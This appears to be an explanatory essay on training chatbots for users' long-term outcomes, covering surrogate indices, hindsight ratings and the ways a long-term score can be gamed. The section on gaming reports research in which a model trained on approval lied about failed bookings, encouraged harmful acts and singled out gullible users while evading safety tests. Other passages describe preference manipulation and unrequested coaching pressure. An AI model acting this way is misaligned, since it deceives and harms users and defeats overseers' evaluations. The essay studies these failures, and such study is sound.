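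Success may also be too rare to learn from. Reinforcement learning compares attempts that went well with attempts that went badly. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), a study of AI agents that run simulated businesses, points out that a small group of attempts may contain no successes, which leaves nothing to compare. If 5% of users in Ruth's position spoke to their manager, 81% of groups of four would contain nobody who had. The researchers could restore a business to its state on a given morning and let several versions of an agent continue from there with the same chance events, but nobody can return Ruth to the fourth evening to try a different reply.

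Anderson and colleagues suggest filling the gap with a second model that predicts the eventual outcome from the conversation so far. The developer can then reward each reply for the change it makes to the prediction:

reward for a reply = predicted chance of success after it − predicted chance before it

Suppose the model predicts a 20% chance that Ruth will speak to her manager. The chance rises to 35% when she names a date, slips to 30% when the chatbot offers another draft, and reaches 60% after she rehearses a refusal. The chatbot's three replies earn 15, −5 and 30 points, which add up to the total rise of 40. The chatbot gains nothing by discouraging her and then encouraging her, because the losses and gains cancel out. Adding these rewards to a reward for the real outcome speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best. If the developer uses them in place of the real outcome,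 the chatbot will learn to raise the prediction, which may be wrong.

### Predicting a slow outcome from early signs

A surrogate index is a formula that predicts a long-term outcome from several early measures. The developer fits it to data from past users whose later outcomes are known. In a new two-week experiment, the developer uses the formula to predict each person's outcome from their early measures, then compares the average prediction for each version of the chatbot.

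*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. The first is that nothing else explains the difference between the groups, which random assignment ensures. The second is that the early measures capture every route by which the chatbot affects the later outcome. This would fail if the chatbot made Ruth more confident but also led her to stop phoning her sister, and the early measures left out contact with her sister. The third is that early measures predict later outcomes in the same way for new users as for past ones.

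Online platforms have relied on such predictions for years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms. A typical task at these platforms is to predict the number of daily users in six months from one week of data. The experts agreed that early and late effects are usually in the same direction. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) analyzed 200 experiments at Netflix and found that decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time.

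The exceptions often involve changes to the quality of what people see. When Facebook stopped demoting clickbait and similar content for some users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse for some people, they at first searched more to find what they wanted, then came back less often. Replacing a soothing chatbot with a coaching one is also a change in quality, so early results from that change may be especially misleading.

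A good index can still be worth optimizing. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), researchers used an index to decide which customers a company should target, and later measured 18-month revenue. Decisions based on the index beat the company's existing practice, while decisions based directly on the first months' revenue showed no detectable improvement over it.

But hardly anyone has records of personal growth, whereas companies record revenue for every customer. Records of ordinary use would also be a poor basis for an index, because people with more free time tend to use a service more both this week and next year. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), ignoring shared causes like this exaggerates long-term effects. Sigerson and colleagues prefer to learn the link between short-term and long-term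 outcomes from many long experiments, which few platforms have.

### When the proxy improves and the outcome gets worse

Statisticians call the worst failure of this method the surrogate paradox. In this invented example, the early measure is whether users feel confident after a month, and the outcome is whether, after six months, they have faced a situation they dreaded. The new chatbot praises users more than the old one did.

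| | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Users who felt confident after a month | 40 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Confident users who faced the situation | 30 of 40 (75%) | 28 of 70 (40%) |
| Other users who faced it | 12 of 60 (20%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| All users who faced it | 42 of 100 | 34 of 100 |

An index fitted to the old chatbot's users predicts that about 58 of the new chatbot's users will face the situation (0.75 × 70 + 0.20 × 30 = 58.5), but only 34 do. Confident users did better with both chatbots. The old chatbot's users had become confident by practising, but many of the new chatbot's users had only been told that they were wonderful.

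*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. People with better early measures must do better later, the new version must not make the early measures worse, and among people with the same early measure, those using the new version must later do at least as well as those using the old one. The example meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because 75% of confident users faced the situation with the old chatbot but only 40% did with the new one. A developer can't check the third condition directly without waiting six months. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) explains that finding a measure that correlates more strongly with the outcome doesn't solve the problem. Even an index that is right on average can hide harm to some people. *A Distributionally Robust Framework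 for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes work by Ma and colleagues on how many people could be worse off despite a better early measure.

Training on an index is riskier than using it once to compare two chatbots. The new chatbot's designer may have made it raise users' confidence through praise by accident, but a training process that tries thousands of ways to raise confidence will almost certainly end up using praise, because praising people is much easier than getting them to practise.

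### Rating advice after the outcome

Another approach is to let people rate a chatbot after they have seen the results of its advice. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated those results, because waiting for real ones is slow and exposing people to bad advice to see what happens is unethical. Its chatbots advised on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, a simulated customer with a requirement, for example a television with 8K resolution, asked the chatbot about three products and chose one or none. A language model then told the customer whether the chosen product met the requirement, before the customer rated the service.

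The order matters because an immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, and the chatbot can inflate those expectations. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to say that televisions had features they lacked. Its ratings rose throughout training while the benefit to customers fell below zero, meaning they would have been better off buying nothing. A simulated outcome may be inaccurate, but the chatbot can't make it more favorable by lying to the customer.

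Liang and colleagues then had 200 people test chatbots trained in both ways. The participants played shoppers with assigned requirements. Benefit was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable one.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
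| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have found the two chatbots equally good. The large differences that appeared later are among the best evidence that training can improve later outcomes without making people like the conversation less. However, the "later" rating came within the same session, and the outcome was a simple fact about a television. To apply the method to Ruth, a developer would need a model that predicts how her manager will react and how she will feel about it in March. If the model wrongly predicted that confronting managers usually goes well, the chatbot would learn to encourage people to confront their managers.

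Newer methods also take later outcomes into account. *CollabLLM* (2025) scores each reply by simulating how the rest of the conversation might go, but the score doesn't include anything that happens after the conversation. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) continues a line of reasoning until its result can be checked, then reassesses the earlier steps. It reports gains on mathematics and on benchmarks of human preference. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains recommenders against simulated users of video and shopping apps. The paper acknowledges that its results measure agreement with the simulator, not real long-term satisfaction. None of these methods has trained a chatbot on what happened in its users' lives over the following months.

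The shopping experiment also had a fixed standard, which a test of personal growth would lack. The shopper needed 8K resolution whatever the chatbot said. But someone who talks to a chatbot every evening for a year may come to want different things, partly because of the chatbot, and will then judge the year by what they now want.

### Ways to game a long-term score

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small, already safety-trained language model to win approval, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. When simulated users wanted and rewarded support for taking drugs or stealing, the model learned to encourage them.

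In a further test, only 2% of the users would reward harmful encouragement, and their descriptions contained hints that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to recognize these users and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This behaviour would barely change an average score, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed it. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training, the harm fell only a little, but the model scored better on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

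The users were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance that some of them would reward harmful replies. Two later events make the general worry more credible, though neither shows a deployed model picking out vulnerable people. Five months after the paper appeared, OpenAI began to withdraw the sycophantic update it had trained partly on real thumbs-up data. Sharma and colleagues later found that real users of Claude gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked disempowering them.

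Carroll, Foote and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that asking users for approval later doesn't remove the incentive to change what they want. In one of their examples, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but would want more of them if he came to believe in them. Showing him the first one scores −100 and each later one scores +100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so a system that plans only one or two steps ahead leaves Bob alone, while one that plans three steps ahead leads him to believe in them.

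A longer horizon can help in other cases. Clickbait attracts clicks but erodes readers' trust over time, so a training objective that counts the later loss discourages it. But Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people in undesirable ways.

A chatbot scored on growth could raise its score in several ways without helping anyone grow:

- **Changing what the user approves of.** Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant finds that easing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables. She ends up eating as badly as before and is happy with the assistant.
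- **Lowering the user's aims.** If the score is progress towards goals, Ruth gets 50% for recovering two Saturdays out of four. She gets 100% if the chatbot first persuades her that her real goal is to feel calmer about working them.
- **Favouring people who are easy to improve.** Suppose one style of coaching raises everyone's coping by 1 point, while another raises it by 2 points for 90 users and lowers it by 5 for the 10 who are struggling most. The second style has the higher average, 1.3 against 1. If those 10 leave before the follow-up, its average rises to 2.

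The first two resemble response shift, in which a person's standards change between surveys, except that training rewards the chatbot for changing them. Developers can make all three harder by recording users' goals before coaching starts, tracking facts such as how many Saturdays they worked, following up with people who leave, and reporting results separately for those who began in the worst state. They can also keep some measures out of training and use them only as a check. If the training score rises while these measures stay flat, the chatbot has probably learned to raise the score without helping users more.

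### Whose judgement counts

Even a score that nobody can game has to reflect someone's idea of a good result. Helen, a hypothetical hospital researcher, has turned down every public speaking invitation for ten years. In January she tells a chatbot that she is content to leave talks to her colleagues. The chatbot keeps raising the subject until she accepts an invitation. From February to June she sleeps badly and is sick before each talk. By December she speaks every month, enjoys it, and is grateful.

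Her colleague Martin starts the year wanting to give talks but afraid to. His chatbot soothes him whenever he mentions them, and he gradually decides that talks are for show-offs. By December he has given none, and he is grateful too.

| Whose judgement counts | Helen, who now gives talks | Martin, who gave up wanting to |
|---|---|---|
| The user in January | Bad result | Bad result |
| The user in December | Good result | Good result |
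| An outside standard that values facing fears | Good result | Bad result |
| Both the January and the December user must approve | Bad result | Bad result |

If the user's earlier judgement counts, the chatbot can't justify itself by changing the user's mind. But this standard may also hold people to views they would have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences while he still believes in some unhealthy patterns of thought, then encourages those patterns long after he might have begun to question them. Following an early wish can also make someone miserable. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one, and an assistant that followed his original ambition would keep him writing.

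The user's later judgement draws on more experience, since by December Helen knows what giving talks is like. But we can't use it to tell her apart from Martin. In philosophy, an adaptive preference is a desire that shrinks to fit what a person can get. Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If a chatbot limited what a user can get, the user's contentment with less isn't evidence that the chatbot helped. Anthropic's test of whether a person would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on a chatbot has the same weakness if they reflect after the chatbot has changed them.

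Adding up how the user felt at each moment also leaves the question open, because the verdict depends on when the developer stops counting. Suppose each of Helen's five bad months counts as −4 and each month after that as +2. In December the total is still −8, although she is already grateful, and it doesn't reach zero until the following April.

An outside standard can separate the two cases, but someone has to choose it. A standard based on growth favours Helen's chatbot, while one based on avoiding distress would have required it to drop the subject in February. The standard could instead be what Helen would want if she were calm and fully informed, but nobody can observe what she would want under those conditions.

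Requiring agreement is the most cautious option. Carroll and colleagues propose accepting a system's behaviour only if the person would consider it at least as good as the system doing nothing, under every set of preferences they might come to have. Doing nothing always passes this test, and in some of their examples it is the only option that passes. They compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They still hope for acceptable compromises, because people have no theory of how to help friends whose wishes change, yet still manage to do it.

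*Transformative Experience* (2014), by the philosopher L. A. Paul, explains why Helen's two judgements are hard to reconcile. Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a child, teach us things we could not have learned otherwise and also change what we care about. We can't choose them by imagining how much we will like the result, because we don't know what it will be like or what we will care about by then. Paul suggests asking instead whether we want to discover who we would become. Public speaking is a milder case, and Helen could ask colleagues who once dreaded it, but Paul's question still suits her. If the chatbot had asked it in January and she had said yes, her earlier and later selves would have had something to agree on, even if she couldn't foresee how she would feel in December.

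Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on Carroll and colleagues' work. They object that a test of unanimous agreement would often recommend inaction, and they regard some influence on people's preferences as unavoidable. Their system would aim for the person's wellbeing, as well as it can estimate it, within limits on how it may change them. One limit concerns later regret:

dissatisfaction with the whole period, judged by the person's final preferences ≤ ε

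Here ε is the most regret the designer will tolerate. Later approval becomes a requirement rather than a quantity to maximize, so the chatbot gains nothing by making Helen more and more grateful.

Martin would pass this test as easily as Helen, so it needs other limits too. Kanwal and Tran add a limit on conflict between layers of preference, which range from passing wants through goals and identity to basic values. In January, Helen might want to avoid talks but also believe that doctors should hear about her results. A chatbot could point out the conflict and let her decide what to do, which would be much easier to defend than wearing her down. Kanwal and Tran only sketch a system. To build it, someone would have to estimate the layers from what people type and decide how much regret and conflict is too much.

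### Paternalism and the limits of consent

Adults are entitled to stay shy, but when Helen said she was content, the chatbot treated her answer as a problem to solve. A friend might have pressed her too, after knowing her for years and seeing her suffering, and would have been only one of several people she listened to. A chatbot company knows her only through what she types, loses nothing if it is wrong, and can give the same push to millions of people. If the company expects users to resist at first and thank it later, it can take every complaint as a sign that the coaching is working. Her eventual gratitude would be weak evidence that she benefited, because the chatbot helped to produce it.

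Anderson and colleagues compare a good assistant to a mentor, a therapist, and a parent who doesn't give in to every request for sweets. Critics could fairly object to the comparison to a parent, because parents have authority over their children that a company does not have over its customers. Mentors and therapists are better models, since adults choose them and can leave.

Today's chatbots already shape people, but that doesn't justify shaping them in some other direction without asking. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorize a system to help them act on their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. They want users to choose for themselves whether to use a system that guides them. Anderson and colleagues also propose an opt-in mode, which would give reasons and let users overrule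 it. They would require providers to disclose what each mode optimizes for.

These safeguards would have changed Helen's year, since she never asked for coaching and told the chatbot that she had no wish to speak. Each also has limits:

- **Opting in.** Someone who agrees to coaching in January can't know what five months of it will feel like. Asking again every few weeks would help, as long as stopping is easy.
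- **Setting goals.** People sometimes choose goals that harm them, or that others have pressed on them. A teenager may sincerely ask for help to eat as little as possible.
- **Giving reasons.** A model may learn to give whatever reasons persuade people. When Williams and colleagues let their trained models write out their reasoning, it was heavily distorted to justify the behaviour that training had rewarded.
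- **Overruling the chatbot.** People can only overrule influence that they notice. If overruling also leads to lower scores, training will teach the chatbot to talk people out of it, so a developer should make sure that it carries no penalty.

Culture makes it harder to choose a default. Denton and colleagues note that standards of wellbeing vary between cultures, and ask developers to state whose welfare they are optimizing and by which values. Refusing to join the family business might be growth for one young man and a breach of duty for another. If 80% of a chatbot's users saw refusing as growth, a model trained on average outcomes would tend to encourage everyone to refuse. Laukkonen and colleagues would let communities adapt AI systems to their own values. But members of a community also disagree, and a daughter who wants to study abroad may need advice that her community would not approve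 of.

Consent protects vulnerable people least. Children can't fully consent, and a delusional person may eagerly agree to more conversation. People who depend heavily on a chatbot are also poorly placed to overrule it, and in Williams and colleagues' experiment the model targeted users who seemed gullible or dependent. A developer can't treat these people's approval, now or later, as proof of benefit, so outside checks such as clinicians' reviews and separate reporting of harms matter more.

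Following people for months also threatens their privacy. Mitchell and colleagues warn that long studies of chatbot users raise concerns about surveillance, and that people who know their conversations are being recorded may behave differently. A record of Ruth's evenings would include her complaints about her manager, her health and perhaps her plans to resign, any of which could hurt her if leaked. Anderson and colleagues would first use their voluntary follow-ups to evaluate chatbots, and would train on the answers only after researchers had validated the measures.

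Evaluation also requires much less data than training. A developer comparing two chatbots needs to know which one Ruth used and whether she still works Saturdays. Training requires working out which of 600 replies helped her, so the developer has to keep the replies and link them to what happened in her life.
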